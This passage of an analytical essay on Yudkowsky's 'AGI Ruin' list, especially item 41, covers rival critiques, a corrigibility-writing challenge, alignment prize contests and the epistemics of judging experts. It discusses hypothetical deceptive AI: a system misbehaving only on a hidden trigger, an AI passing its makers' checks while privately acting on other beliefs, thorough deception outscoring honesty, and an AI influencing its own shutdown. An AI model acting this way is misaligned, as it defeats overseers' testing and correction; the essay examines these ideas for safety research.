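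His other four were also about the limits of particular safety methods. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it not to, cannot guarantee that the system is not deceptive. For example, a system might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but its developers might never be able to find them. He also argued from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, that no general method can examine a program and decide how it will behave, though developers can still look for some internal feature that guarantees the behaviour they want. He warned that a system trained to care only about its immediate task could still deceive people by cooperating with other copies of itself.

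The remaining one is nearly the same as ARC's point about penalising slow answers. Hubinger wrote that the fastest way to search for algorithms is not to search for the fastest algorithm. He had cited ARC's report in his own mapping, so the agreement is not evidence that they found the difficulty separately. It does show that at least two other researchers already knew of a difficulty missing from Yudkowsky's list. A more direct challenge, to write about corrigibility, followed later in the month.

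Another defender argued that Yudkowsky's list explained why the present course looks doomed much more clearly than anything available elsewhere, and did so frankly. The texts in Hubinger's mapping are scattered, and several evaluate proposals that their writers hoped might work. A newcomer would have had to assemble the case for doom from a dozen or so documents.

But the list was not a complete case either. One reader complained that Yudkowsky never directly argued that an AGI would try to kill everyone, and only said so in passing while making other points. Another replied that they had first heard of instrumental convergence that day, and that removing anyone who might shut you down was one of the first examples they had thought of. More importantly, frankness depends largely on willingness, while item 41 is a claim about ability. If other researchers had the ideas but did not state them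 bluntly in one place, they may have lacked the nerve or the conviction.

### Why people kept quiet

The best evidence comes from a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research. When the list came out, he privately wrote down his disagreements with it. After Christiano published his reply, the student compared the two and found eleven points in common and a few that only he had made. One of the shared points was that nobody else had written such a list because it was "not an especially helpful document" and others had not thought it a priority.

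Yudkowsky asked him why he had kept it private. The student gave his reasons in order of importance:

- Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort.
- Nobody knew his name, and he was afraid that people would take him for a self-impressed newcomer.
- He expected somebody more established to write a better rebuttal, as Christiano then did.
- He was generally anxious about posting his thoughts.
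- He was angry about the list and worried that it would show.

He put about one per cent of his hesitation down to a plan to invite Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture.

He was only criticising an existing list, but the example shows that a person can write such a document without leaving a public trace. If Christiano had not replied, the student would probably have been counted among the people who had nothing to say.

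Other people gave similar accounts. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger thezvi said he had not planned to write a response, for fear of wasting time and making stupid errors, but anonymous sponsors paid him to do it. A commenter who disagreed with several parts of the list had held back because their objections depended on a way of thinking about values that they had not yet managed to explain. Another told Yudkowsky that when a respected leader says nobody else can do original work, most people conclude that they should shut up. Someone else thought that fear of disagreeing with high-status people mattered less than all the usual reasons for not publishing.

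Yudkowsky suspected that people were waiting for somebody prominent to speak. He wrote that this would explain why the tone of discussion about AI safety changed so quickly once he "came right out and was first to say everybody's dead". If he was right, other people already held very pessimistic views but hadn't published them. This counts against his reasoning in item 41, where the only other explanation of the silence that he considered at any length was a lack of writing skill.

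In the preamble, which MIRI reproduces with the list, Yudkowsky wrote that he had failed several times to produce a well-organised version and published this one because the alternative was publishing nothing. So the one person everybody agrees could write the list went years without writing it, even though he thought the subject was a matter of life and death.

An able researcher might also not have written the list because they thought it was wrong. Item 19 is the claim that no known training method can reliably make an AI care about particular things in the world, rather than what its sensors and rewards register. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought this was already false in 2022, and cited a research project on "natural abstractions" introduced in April 2021. Another said developers still had no reliable way to steer what an AI ends up caring about. Someone who agreed with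 the first participant could have understood the difficulty and still left it off a list of reasons why everyone will die.

Once the list existed, people found time to write about it. The forum copy links to responses by thezvi (13 June 2022) and Christiano (19 June), and to the opinions of DeepMind's alignment team (12 August). The list prompted all of these, but they show how much it matters to have an occasion to write.

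### How much the silence proves

Suppose that n people could have written a list like Yudkowsky's, and that each had the same probability p of publishing one by June 2022. If they decided independently, the chance that none of them published is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several values of n and p.

| People able to write it | 5% chance each | 20% chance each | 50% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
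| 3 | 86% | 51% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% | under one in a billion |

If ten people were able to write such a list and each had a 5 per cent chance of publishing one, it was more likely than not that none of them would. If each had a 50 per cent chance, that outcome was very unlikely. The inference therefore depends on how likely an able person was to publish, which Yudkowsky did not estimate.

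Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that ten other people could have written the list and that nobody else could. If each of the ten had a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the fact that nobody else published should raise their confidence that nobody else could have written it from 50 per cent to about 63 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it should rise to 99.9 per cent. For the chance that nobody published to fall below one in twenty, there would have to be 59 able people at 5 per cent each, or five at 50 per cent each.

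The assumption that people decided independently favours Yudkowsky's argument, because many of the reasons for silence affect everyone at once. Suppose there was an even chance that the researchers all shared some reason not to write a list of reasons why AI will kill everyone, such as thinking it was a poor use of time. Then the chance of silence was at least 50 per cent, no matter how many of them were able to write it or how willing they would otherwise have been. Waiting for a more established person to write the list has the same effect, and Yudkowsky was the obvious person to wait for.

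There is a case for a figure higher than 5 per cent. These researchers wrote a great deal, much of it on the same forum, and five years is a long time. Anyone who expected everyone to die and could explain why also had a strong motive to do so. But that motive applies mainly to people who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. Christiano agreed that catastrophe was a serious possibility but thought much of the argument for near-certainty was overconfident, and he and his colleagues spent their time on the ARC report instead.

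The estimate also depends on what counts as a comparable document. Hardly anyone was likely to write a list much like Yudkowsky's, with the same selection of points and the same bluntness, so the lack of one is almost no evidence that others couldn't. If any careful account of several lethal difficulties counts, able people were much more likely to write one, and ARC already had.

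## Attempts to test the ability directly

After Hubinger's comment on earlier versions of the ideas had become the top-rated reply, somebody told Yudkowsky that if he wanted to show that nobody else could write such a list, he could have asked other people to try. Later in June 2022, he responded with a challenge, *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*.

He did not expect much from it. He wrote that such tests persuade nobody, that people dislike them, and that he did not really believe in them himself, because he would fail many tests that other people built around what they found easy. But people had asked, and he acknowledged that he might be pleasantly surprised.

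### The corrigibility challenge

Yudkowsky was co-writing an online novel featuring a character from dath ilan, a fictional civilisation far more careful about AI than ours. The next instalment would list the principles dath ilan would follow if it had to build a limited AI in a hurry, to carry out one task without destroying the world. He challenged readers to write something better on the subject before he published his. His version was 2,169 words long and took him an afternoon to write. He planned to publish it in a day or so, after at most an hour or two of polishing.

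He named four principles in advance. He credited quantilization (choosing at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one) to the researcher Jessica Taylor. He credited myopia (caring only about near-term results) to someone whose name he was unsure of, and a commenter suggested Christiano. As far as he knew, he had invented all the others, including low impact (causing few side effects) and shutdownability. He said ideas on the level of low impact had always seemed easy to propose and much harder to make work.

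So entrants had a subject, a format and four examples, which is a strong cue. They also had to supply remedies, while item 41 is about finding difficulties. A good remedy addresses a particular way an AI could go wrong, but a person can repeat the remedy without having seen the problem. *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility* (Udell, 2022) reproduces Yudkowsky's instalment. Thomas Kwa later proposed a better exercise in a comment on Udell's piece, which was to write out the failures that each principle guards against and say how likely they are.

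Some readers criticized the format at the time. One pointed out that the people best able to do this tend to be too busy to do it at such short notice. Another could not tell whether Yudkowsky wanted descriptions of how the AI should behave or precautions for its engineers to take.

### The main entries

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote fifteen points in about 40 minutes. He marked two of them, myopia and settling for a good enough result, as already mentioned. The others included a penalty on acquiring resources, based on how much someone could learn about distant parts of the world from the AI's internal state. If the state showed what had happened to a remote asteroid, the AI had probably been interfering with the asteroid. He also proposed tripwires, fast external watchdogs, a penalty that grows with each step of reasoning, and a separate system to translate the AI's thinking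 for humans.

One reply called Kulveit's list the best so far and "what to beat". Another criticized his third point, an AI whose final goal is to stop existing and whose simplest way to do so is to finish its task. The critic thought a strong AI might instead destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild the AI. Kulveit had not mentioned this danger, and the critic found it by reading his proposal, which makes the exchange a small example of the ability described in item 41.

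Kulveit thought that a capable writer, with help from GPT-3 (a language model of the time) and existing texts, could expand his notes tenfold in a few hours to a few days, but he saw no point in doing so. He would happily agree that Yudkowsky was better than anyone else at writing fiction about alignment, but he understood the disputed claim to be that nobody else could invent such principles.

John Wentworth, another researcher, spent one to two hours thinking and up to an hour writing. He started from the idea that a corrigible system should fail safely, so that its makers might get more than one try. It should stop at the first sign of a problem and explain the failure as clearly as possible. His two largest principles were locality and understandability. Locality means that the AI avoids affecting, reasoning about or optimising anything outside a small region of space and time that contains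 no users, no other people and none of the AI's own hardware. Understandability means that it reasons in concepts that humans share.

Wentworth noticed that his principles conflict, because an AI cannot avoid accidental effects outside its region without thinking about what lies outside. He recommended choosing tasks where the conflict does not arise, and having the system stop with an error message when it does. He expected such a system to do nothing directly useful at first, but thought its error messages would make the confused humans less confused over time. He also warned that designers who keep fixing the failures they see may select for hidden ones. He was not sure that Yudkowsky's use of "corrigibility" referred to one coherent thing.

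A list by Lauro Langosco dealt more with the AI's conduct. For example, the AI should do something that completes the task with more than 99 per cent probability and not try to raise that probability further. It should imitate a helpful human where possible, and halt if carrying out its instructions would make it harder to shut down. Langosco wrote the list before reading any other comments and said that most of it was obviously unoriginal.

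Christiano declined to write a list. He thought a long catalogue of properties such as "shuts down when asked" was the wrong level of abstraction for building or understanding a corrigible system, and he expected the outcome to depend on taste. He did suggest why corrigible behaviour might form a natural category. Suppose a cleaner breaks a valuable vase, and the owner rates the cleaner's response on what she can see. She might, for example, give 8 out of 10 for telling her, 5 for cleaning up without mentioning it, 2 for a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, and 10 for buying an identical vase and inventing an elaborate story, because then she notices nothing wrong. Honesty and thorough deception therefore both score well, and everything in between scores badly.

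If AI behaves like this, a gradual training process that starts from honesty would have to pass through lower scores before reaching successful deception. It should also be fairly easy to teach a system to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. Christiano did not think any method based on this gap would work reliably. A commenter asked whether there might be a path round the low scores when behaviour can vary in many ways instead of along one scale. Christiano conceded that nobody can write down a space of behaviours in which the two kinds are cleanly separate, and that the problem would probably be solved if somebody could.

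Research ability often includes deciding that a question is badly posed, and a test with a fixed format penalises this. An examiner who counted principles would have given Christiano's comment no marks, although one reader thought it gave a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read.

### How the entries compare with Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's instalment has sixteen principles. The last is a general understanding of corrigibility from which an AI could work out the rest, and he warns against attempting it in a hurry. Some of his principles closely match the entries. Conceptual legibility, the principle that the AI should think in concepts its operators could describe briefly, is nearly the same as Wentworth's understandability. Taskishness, which means among other things that the AI should not care about the difference between a 99.9 and a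 99.99 per cent chance of success, is close to Langosco's 99 per cent rule.

The most striking match concerns a less obvious danger that Yudkowsky imagined, in which an AI comes to suspect it is inside a simulation run by hostile aliens and changes its behaviour to satisfy them. His answer was that the AI should not model other minds at all. Langosco also listed a belief in manipulative aliens running a simulation as something to prevent, and said the AI should simulate other intelligences as little as its task allows. Wentworth told the AI not to reason about users, other people or other agents. Kulveit instead proposed keeping the AI unsure whether it was in a simulation, to discourage bad behaviour. If Yudkowsky is right, Kulveit's proposal encourages the kind of reasoning the AI should avoid.

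The three lists also omit Yudkowsky's advice against giving a hastily built AI a full account of what humans value. A single reversed sign could make a system that knows exactly what we want produce exactly what we don't want, and other powerful agents could threaten it with those outcomes. Kulveit even included a learned model of human values as one of his checks. The lists also lack Yudkowsky's opening principle, that the system should have no conscious experience, because building a limited servant that could feel would be wrong.

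Yudkowsky's list, in turn, has nothing like Wentworth's warning about selecting for invisible failures. The two also differed on how to resolve the conflict between staying local and avoiding distant side effects. Yudkowsky would have a separate component judge distant effects, answering only yes or no and taking no part in planning. This is arguably better than Wentworth's answer because it lets the system attempt more tasks.

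One commenter hoped Yudkowsky and Christiano would grade the entries, but neither published an overall verdict, and nobody else graded them systematically. In the discussion under Udell's post, Kwa quickly estimated that most of the difference between Yudkowsky's list and those of Kulveit and Wentworth was taste, as Christiano had predicted, and that no list was clearly superior. After talking to Yudkowsky, Kwa better understood where the principles came from and thought Yudkowsky's list was "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still largely a matter of taste. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic.

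The challenge weakens the claim that only one person could produce this kind of material. Several people wrote substantial lists in an hour or two, with overlaps beyond the four examples they had been given. It is much weaker evidence that they could have found the underlying difficulties unprompted, because most of them had been reading about those difficulties for years, often in Yudkowsky's own writing.

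### A single question about arithmetic

Yudkowsky had tried a smaller test much earlier. He asked people why it would be hard to make an AGI that believed 222 + 222 = 555, and gave up when enough of them objected to the framing.

When Yudkowsky mentioned this in the discussion of his list, one commenter thought the answer was too easy for any competent person to miss. Their answer was that false beliefs make it harder to find your way around the world and lead to more false beliefs. They suspected that Yudkowsky had made it sound like a trick question and then counted requests for clarification as failures. Someone replied that the commenter had explained why an AI with this belief would have difficulties, when the question was why its makers would have difficulty installing the belief. The commenter later said they had misread the question.

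Someone else gave a fuller answer in three parts. First, a useful AI needs a process for correcting beliefs that conflict with evidence, so its makers would have to shield the false sum from this process, and then protect that shield from it as well. Second, the AI needs a process for finding general patterns, which would soon expose the conflict with the rest of arithmetic. Third, the AI might conclude that humans just want to hear "555" in reply to one odd question. It would then pass every check its makers ran while still using 444 in its plans.

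Another commenter found a way for the AI to avoid the false sum. It could multiply both numbers by four, add 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and divide by four to get 444.

This question separates weak answers from strong ones quite well. The third part of the fuller answer is especially good, because it moves from arithmetic to a general problem with testing an AI by asking it questions. But respondents could not know whether one sentence was enough or Yudkowsky wanted a full account of the technical difficulties. One commenter rejected the premise, and had written a paper on why it would be easy to give an AGI this belief and how doing so could help with safety. An examiner would have to decide whether to grade that response as a failure or as the best answer.

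### Two contests with judges

The AI Alignment Awards offered money for new ideas on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. The contest received 118 submissions and announced its winners in 2023. Seven submissions won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The final judges were Wentworth, Ngo and Nate Soares of MIRI.

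The judges sometimes rewarded insight into a problem even when they doubted the proposed solution. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for work on how an AI might pursue something that merely accompanies its intended goal, as human love for children accompanies the spread of genes. Wentworth wrote that the proposal was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of the issue, and of a part of the problem that people usually understand less well.

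Maximilian Snyder also won $11,000, for a proof that two sensible requirements for an AI that accepts shutdown cannot both hold. One requirement is that, between two actions with the same chance of shutdown, the AI prefers the one with the higher expected value. The other is that if one action is better than another when shutdown happens and also better when it does not, the AI prefers it, no matter how the two actions affect the chance of shutdown. This is meant to keep the AI from paying to influence whether anyone shuts it down. Four actions with suitable numbers are enough to produce a contradiction:

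| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown, so the AI prefers A to B under the first requirement. It prefers C to D for the same reason. Under the second requirement, it prefers B to C because B is worth more in both cases, and likewise D to A. Its preferences are therefore circular, since it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Any design for such an AI has to give up one of the requirements. Soares expected the result to be useful for examining proposals, since one can ask which requirement each one abandons.

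The organisers had supplied the topic but not this obstacle, so Snyder's proof is fairly good evidence that Snyder could find a problem when given a topic. Anyone can also check the proof, which isn't true of most arguments in the field.

The choice of judges was more controversial. When the organisers announced the contest, a researcher who had published several papers on corrigibility complained that the experienced judges came from a somewhat insular part of the field. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how less radical entries would fare. He thought the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved and the open problem was getting developers to use the solutions. He offered to join the panel, and the organisers asked him to send more information about himself. Judges convinced that corrigibility is unsolved might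 well mark down an entrant who argued that it is largely solved.

ARC had run a larger contest in early 2022, for methods of getting an AI to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16 per cent of proposals won a full prize, compared with 6 per cent in the AI Alignment Awards, but the standards were too different to compare the entrants on this basis. For each proposed method, ARC looked for a counterexample, meaning a plausible story in which the method fails. Entrants therefore had good reason to look for counterexamples themselves before submitting.

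Both contests show that outsiders can do work that established researchers are willing to pay for. But the prizes went mainly to proposed solutions, and the figures cover only what people submitted, so they miss cases where someone found a fatal flaw in their own idea and dropped it.

### What publication does to the test

Yudkowsky's list can no longer test whether someone could have written it. Anyone who has read it carefully could reproduce a good part of it, and anyone who has spent a year in the field has heard many of its arguments from other people. AI models' training data almost certainly include the list and thousands of comments on it, so a model that produced 40 of the 43 items today might just be repeating them.

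The smaller tests had this problem within days. A question of this kind works only once per person, and hardly at all after a good answer is public. After Yudkowsky's instalment came out, a commenter under *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* warned people who were still writing not to look at it, in case it anchored them. Someone responding to the arithmetic question suggested leaving it unanswered so that others could try it, but then posted an answer.

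### The nearest measurements

Some recent experiments ask people to find a problem that nobody has described to them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. However, the teams knew they were looking for concerning behaviour, and they had a finished model to experiment on. An alignment researcher in Yudkowsky's sense would have to see the problem in the training plan before anyone built the model.

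Evaluators can also measure AI models' research judgment by giving them open-ended research tasks and seeing how well they choose experiments. Choosing good experiments is a large part of research. But each task has a stated goal, and the experiments show whether the model is getting closer to it.

Tasks of this kind do not measure whether a model would notice that the goal itself is a mistake, or that a method which passes every experiment would fail in a much more capable system. A model could be excellent at improving item 27's lie detector without ever considering what the network would learn from being trained against it.

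### What a fairer test would need

A better test would use unpublished proposals. AI companies and research groups must have many abandoned plans, some of which failed for reasons that became clear only later. An organiser could collect these plans in their original form, remove the names, and keep a sealed record of what went wrong. The collection should also include some plans that worked, so that a candidate couldn't do well by predicting that every plan would fail.

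The instructions also matter, because asking people to find the flaw tells them there is one. The organiser could ask half the candidates to find faults and the other half to do something else with the same plan, such as scheduling its first three months of work. Anyone in the second group who raises the fatal flaw has found it without a cue. The difference between the groups would show how much a cue helps, which nobody in the dispute over item 41 has measured. Afterwards, all the candidates could judge a mixture of real and spurious flaws, which would measure recognition in the same people.

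The test would have to be fairly long. Suppose a strong candidate finds 60 per cent of flaws and a weak one finds 20 per cent. With eight flawed plans and a pass mark of four, the strong candidate would fail about 17 per cent of the time and the weak one would pass about 6 per cent of the time. With 24 flawed plans and a pass mark of ten, these error rates fall to about 2 and 1 per cent. At two hours a plan, the flawed plans alone would take 48 hours, so candidates would need to be paid.

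Graders should come from several camps, including MIRI, the AI companies and academic machine learning, and should not know who wrote which answer. They would disagree about some flaws, and choosing graders whom all sides trust is also a problem. It would help to give most weight to flaws that experiments had already confirmed, and to credit candidates for new flaws if later experiments confirmed them.

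Scoring against later events works only if people record precise predictions beforehand. In the discussion of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, one person claimed that many of Yudkowsky's critics had predicted the course of AI quite accurately. Another replied that this was basically true only of Christiano, that his lead over Yudkowsky was not huge, and that he had made mistakes too, including losing a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The bet could be settled because it had clear terms, but who had been right overall was still debatable four years after the list.

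Even a well-run test of this kind would cover only flaws that show up in systems people can safely build and study. Yudkowsky is most worried about flaws that appear later. The organiser could include plans for much more capable systems, but then the graders would have only arguments to judge by. A high score on the confirmed flaws would be some reason to trust a candidate's judgment about the others, if the two kinds of flaw take similar skills to find.

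## Whether the test is circular

Even graders who do not know who wrote an answer have to decide which difficulties are real. Critics of the generation test suspect that Yudkowsky has already decided this for them. Their charge has five steps:

- A core alignment researcher is someone who can find the real difficulties unprompted.
- Only core alignment researchers can reliably tell which difficulties are real.
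- Yudkowsky is the only known core researcher, so the difficulties on his list are the real ones.
- Anyone who rejects a central item has missed a real difficulty, and so is not a core researcher.
- Objections from people who are not core researchers carry no weight against the list.

If all five steps hold, nobody can criticise the list without failing the test.

Yudkowsky accepts in item 41 that core researchers find difficulties unprompted, and he comes close to accepting that only they can judge the work. He wrote in item 38 that the field has no "recognition function" for distinguishing real progress, and in item 40 that funders can't tell good work from bad "without me standing over their shoulders evaluating everything".

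But he grants that the list contains mistakes and counts correcting one as equal to writing the list, so a critic can pass the test by correctly disagreeing with him. Rejecting an item therefore doesn't prove that someone has missed a real difficulty, so the argument fails.

Marking the answers is also circular. Yudkowsky thinks developers will have to make a system safe while it is weak and then rely on that safety after a drastic jump in intelligence. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that existing methods need no such jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Depending only on what they already believed about AI training, one examiner could give his reply the highest mark for finding a flaw in Yudkowsky's list, and another could give it the lowest for missing one of the list's central difficulties.

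The definition of competence is not circular, because whether a training method would produce a deceptive AI is a fact about the method, regardless of what anyone thinks. But checking who is competent can be circular when the only available judges are people whose own competence is in dispute.

One passage comes close to ruling out dissent in advance. In item 15, Yudkowsky used human evolution as a warning about AI training and predicted that people would "rationalize" reasons why the comparison fails. He advised scepticism towards anyone who ignores the warning, especially if they do not name "equally lethal and dangerous things" that will go wrong instead. A critic who thinks the danger is smaller has no equally lethal problems to name.

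In practice he has been less rigid. Before the list came out, he had named Christiano as one of the few people doing unusually good work, even though they disagreed about much of it. He therefore did not count everyone who disagreed with him as incompetent.

### Can the field recognise progress?

The claim in item 38 had already caused an argument on the forum. One researcher complained that Yudkowsky dismissed nearly everyone's work without offering usable criticism, and that newcomers concluded nobody was doing anything valuable. The researcher thought that people who say all current work will fail need to show why.

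A reply from the MIRI side was that Yudkowsky did think some work was better than the rest, including work by people outside MIRI. His complaint was that even the best of it fell far short of what humanity needed. A person can judge which work is better without knowing whether any of it is good enough.

The field can recognise some progress. Snyder's proof about shutdown is correct no matter who reads it. Christiano also pointed to toy models of alignment failures, unmet standards for reading a network's internals, and unanswered theoretical questions. Researchers could tell if they reached any of these targets. He agreed with Yudkowsky that many projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that researchers will not get clear feedback from reality about which comparisons are right. So the field can check many of the pieces, but it has no agreed way to tell whether they add up to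 a safe superintelligence.

Item 38 is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because if the field cannot recognise progress, he needs to explain how he can. He may well be able to spot lethal difficulties, but he admits that he cannot describe this ability, so other people cannot check it.

### Chess players and mathematicians

Experts in many fields judge one another without trouble. A chess player's rating depends on her opponents' ratings, which depend on their opponents' ratings. But a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76 per cent against him, and anyone who knows the rules can count the results. If she scores 40 per cent over 100 games, her rating will fall, even if grandmasters admire her style.

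Mathematicians also decide among themselves what is interesting and who deserves a job. An unknown with a valid proof can still change their minds, because they have to find a faulty step or accept the conclusion. Christiano used mathematics as an analogy for how he and Yudkowsky ought to settle their differences. In his example, two mathematicians have opposite hunches about a theorem, both based on years of proving similar theorems, and they should settle the matter by the ordinary rules of proof.

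Both fields produce some results that even the losing side of a dispute has to accept. A newcomer can produce such a result without anyone's permission, and the results come often enough to expose a bad judge. Alignment has a few results like this, but none on whether methods that work on today's systems will also work on much stronger ones, the question that most divides Yudkowsky and Christiano.

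### A novice between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could choose between two people who claim expertise and contradict each other. The novice has no opinions she trusts on the subject. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by third parties, signs of bias, and track records. Suppose she has just read Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply.

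A novice reading Yudkowsky and Christiano cannot check most of their arguments. Both documents contain many statements that Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. She can still watch how the two experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers, the first probably knows more, although a skilled debater can give the same impression. This does not help her much here, because Christiano wrote that he had mostly stated his disagreements without argument, and he complained that Yudkowsky's side had mostly not written down its arguments publicly.

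A novice could count how many experts agree with each side. Goldman objects that followers add nothing if they would repeat their leader's opinion whether or not it was true. Suppose an expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. If the novice starts out 50 per cent confident in a claim, the expert's agreement should raise her confidence to 67 per cent. A second, independent expert of the same quality should raise it to 80 per cent, but a follower who copies the first should leave it at 67.

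This weakens the support that Yudkowsky gets from colleagues who learned the subject from him, but it also weakens the support for his critics. A later review of Christiano's post said that most people working on the problem held views closer to his than to Yudkowsky's, but many of them have read the same papers or worked for the same few companies. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. So she should probably give the numbers less weight without ignoring them.

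Third parties are even less help. Goldman notes that credentials rest on agreement with the people who award them. A doctorate in machine learning shows that established researchers approved of someone's methods, but Yudkowsky thinks those researchers do not understand the alignment problem. The novice would have to settle that dispute before deciding which credentials to trust.

Signs of bias are easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies did. Researchers at AI companies have a financial interest in believing that alignment is manageable. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades, including in a book, that current methods will not achieve alignment, and he would lose much of his reputation if he were wrong.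 The novice has reason to discount both sides' claims but no obvious way to tell which to discount more.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Ordinary people cannot check this now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right can prove her expertise to people who have none. A track record cannot support Yudkowsky's main claim in this way, because the event that would confirm it would kill everyone, but it can support his lesser claims about how AI systems will behave before then.

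Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more doubtful that a novice in such cases can reliably reach a better justified judgment. Given most of Goldman's evidence, a novice who reads both documents should remain unsure.

### Whether alignment is a cognitive island

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if you need expertise in it to recognise an expert. A subject is an island when outsiders have no test of their own for expertise in it and it has no link to another subject where they do have one. Outsiders can't test expertise in particle physics directly, but it isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics may be islands.

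Parts of alignment fail the first condition. An outsider cannot test the claim that a method will keep a superintelligence under control, though a customer can check a company's promise that its model will not delete their files.

On the second condition, alignment seems to have a good link to machine learning, which produces products that anyone can try, but this link does not help much with Yudkowsky's main question. Aeroplanes that stay in the air are evidence that aeronautical engineers know their subject, because badly engineered ones would crash. But Christiano himself expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, in which case a useful product is poor evidence that its makers have solved it.

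Alignment as a whole is not a cognitive island, but the part that most concerns Yudkowsky is close to one. Nguyen suggests calling a near-island a "cognitive swamp", where tests and links exist but are hard to use.

Nguyen thinks experts can still be useful on an island. A complete novice cannot find one, but somebody with partial expertise can, and can even recognise someone more expert than herself. In one of his examples, an academic adviser keeps producing new arguments against a student's considered views, and the student usually finds them better than her own and changes her mind. She is still relying on her own judgment, but the good arguments keep coming from the adviser, which is a reason to think he knows more.

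Probably the best defence of the generation test against the charge of circularity is that a reader does not have to assume Yudkowsky is competent. She can judge each difficulty on his list for herself, and she may find many that he saw and she had missed, but that she now accepts.

How much this proves depends on how well the reader rejects bad arguments. The reader from earlier in this report accepts 90 per cent of real difficulties and 60 per cent of spurious ones. Her accepting nine out of ten difficulties from a stranger is nearly ten times as likely if all ten are real as if all ten are spurious. If she instead accepted 90 per cent of spurious difficulties too, the result would not be evidence either way, but she would still feel that the stranger had taught her a great deal.

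Somebody with poor judgment picks poor advisers, who confirm her mistakes and lead her to trust people who share them. Nguyen calls this danger a runaway echo chamber. Nobody has to be lazy or dishonest for it to happen. It could happen to a pessimist who is impressed by every frightening argument, or to an optimist who trusts colleagues because they find the same arguments far-fetched.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2018) uses "echo chamber" only for groups that actively exclude and discredit outside voices. Item 41 could encourage this if readers took it to mean that dissenters lack the necessary ability. But Christiano's reply is among the best-known documents on the forum where Yudkowsky posted his list, so dissenting voices have hardly been excluded.

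Nguyen also explains why the test could help one person but fail as a public standard. On an island, people with different judgment will choose different experts, so no method of certifying experts can satisfy everyone. A research director who trusts her own judgment could reasonably hire people who keep showing her difficulties she had missed. But she could not use their success to convince a rival director who thinks the difficulties are imaginary.

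### When writing the list would be a mistake

Some critics go further and think the list is based on a mistaken view of the problem. If they are right, a candidate who wrote a similar list unprompted would show that she shared the mistake.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this objection to several of Yudkowsky's items on outer and inner alignment. Yudkowsky worries that no training score perfectly tracks what we want, since an AI could earn a high score by deceiving the people who award it. On this view, any AI that strongly pursued the score would be lethal.

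Turner replied that the score does not have to express what we want, because its purpose is to change how the network thinks. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not care about lifted paws, and the treat is useful because of the habits it builds. On this view, looking for a score that is safe to maximise distracts researchers from what they should ask, which is what each round of training does to the network's motives.

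Turner also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is the only known case of a training process producing a general intelligence with goals of its own. Each person's brain learns values during life, partly through its own reward system, and this has happened billions of times. Turner thinks this learning resembles AI training more closely than evolution does. Christiano preferred a comparison with animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have both traits, at least within the current range of human abilities.

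The pessimists can fairly answer some of this. Yudkowsky already says in item 16 that training on a score does not make an AI pursue that score, so he and Turner agree on more than their language suggests. Many of the difficulties also remain when described in Turner's terms. If human raters give high marks to a convincing lie, training will strengthen whatever habits produced the lie, whether or not the AI ever cares about marks. Turner still expects it to be hard to avoid instilling the wrong values by accident, and does not claim that anyone knows how to give a superintelligence the right ones.

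But the translation changes which difficulties are central. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, imagining what Yudkowsky would say, wrote that many civilisations would die because their version of the list left off one item or included ten distracting ones. If the details matter this much, disagreement about them among capable people is a serious problem. Christiano, who thinks the choice of important ideas mostly reflects Yudkowsky's personal focus, would expect another able researcher's list to emphasise different difficulties.

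The pessimists can also answer that if nobody has a neutral test for who understands superintelligence, the optimists building it at AI companies cannot show that their own judgment is sound either. This is a strong argument for caution, but it gives no reason to trust Yudkowsky's judgment over Christiano's, because it applies equally to both.

### Three ways out of the circle

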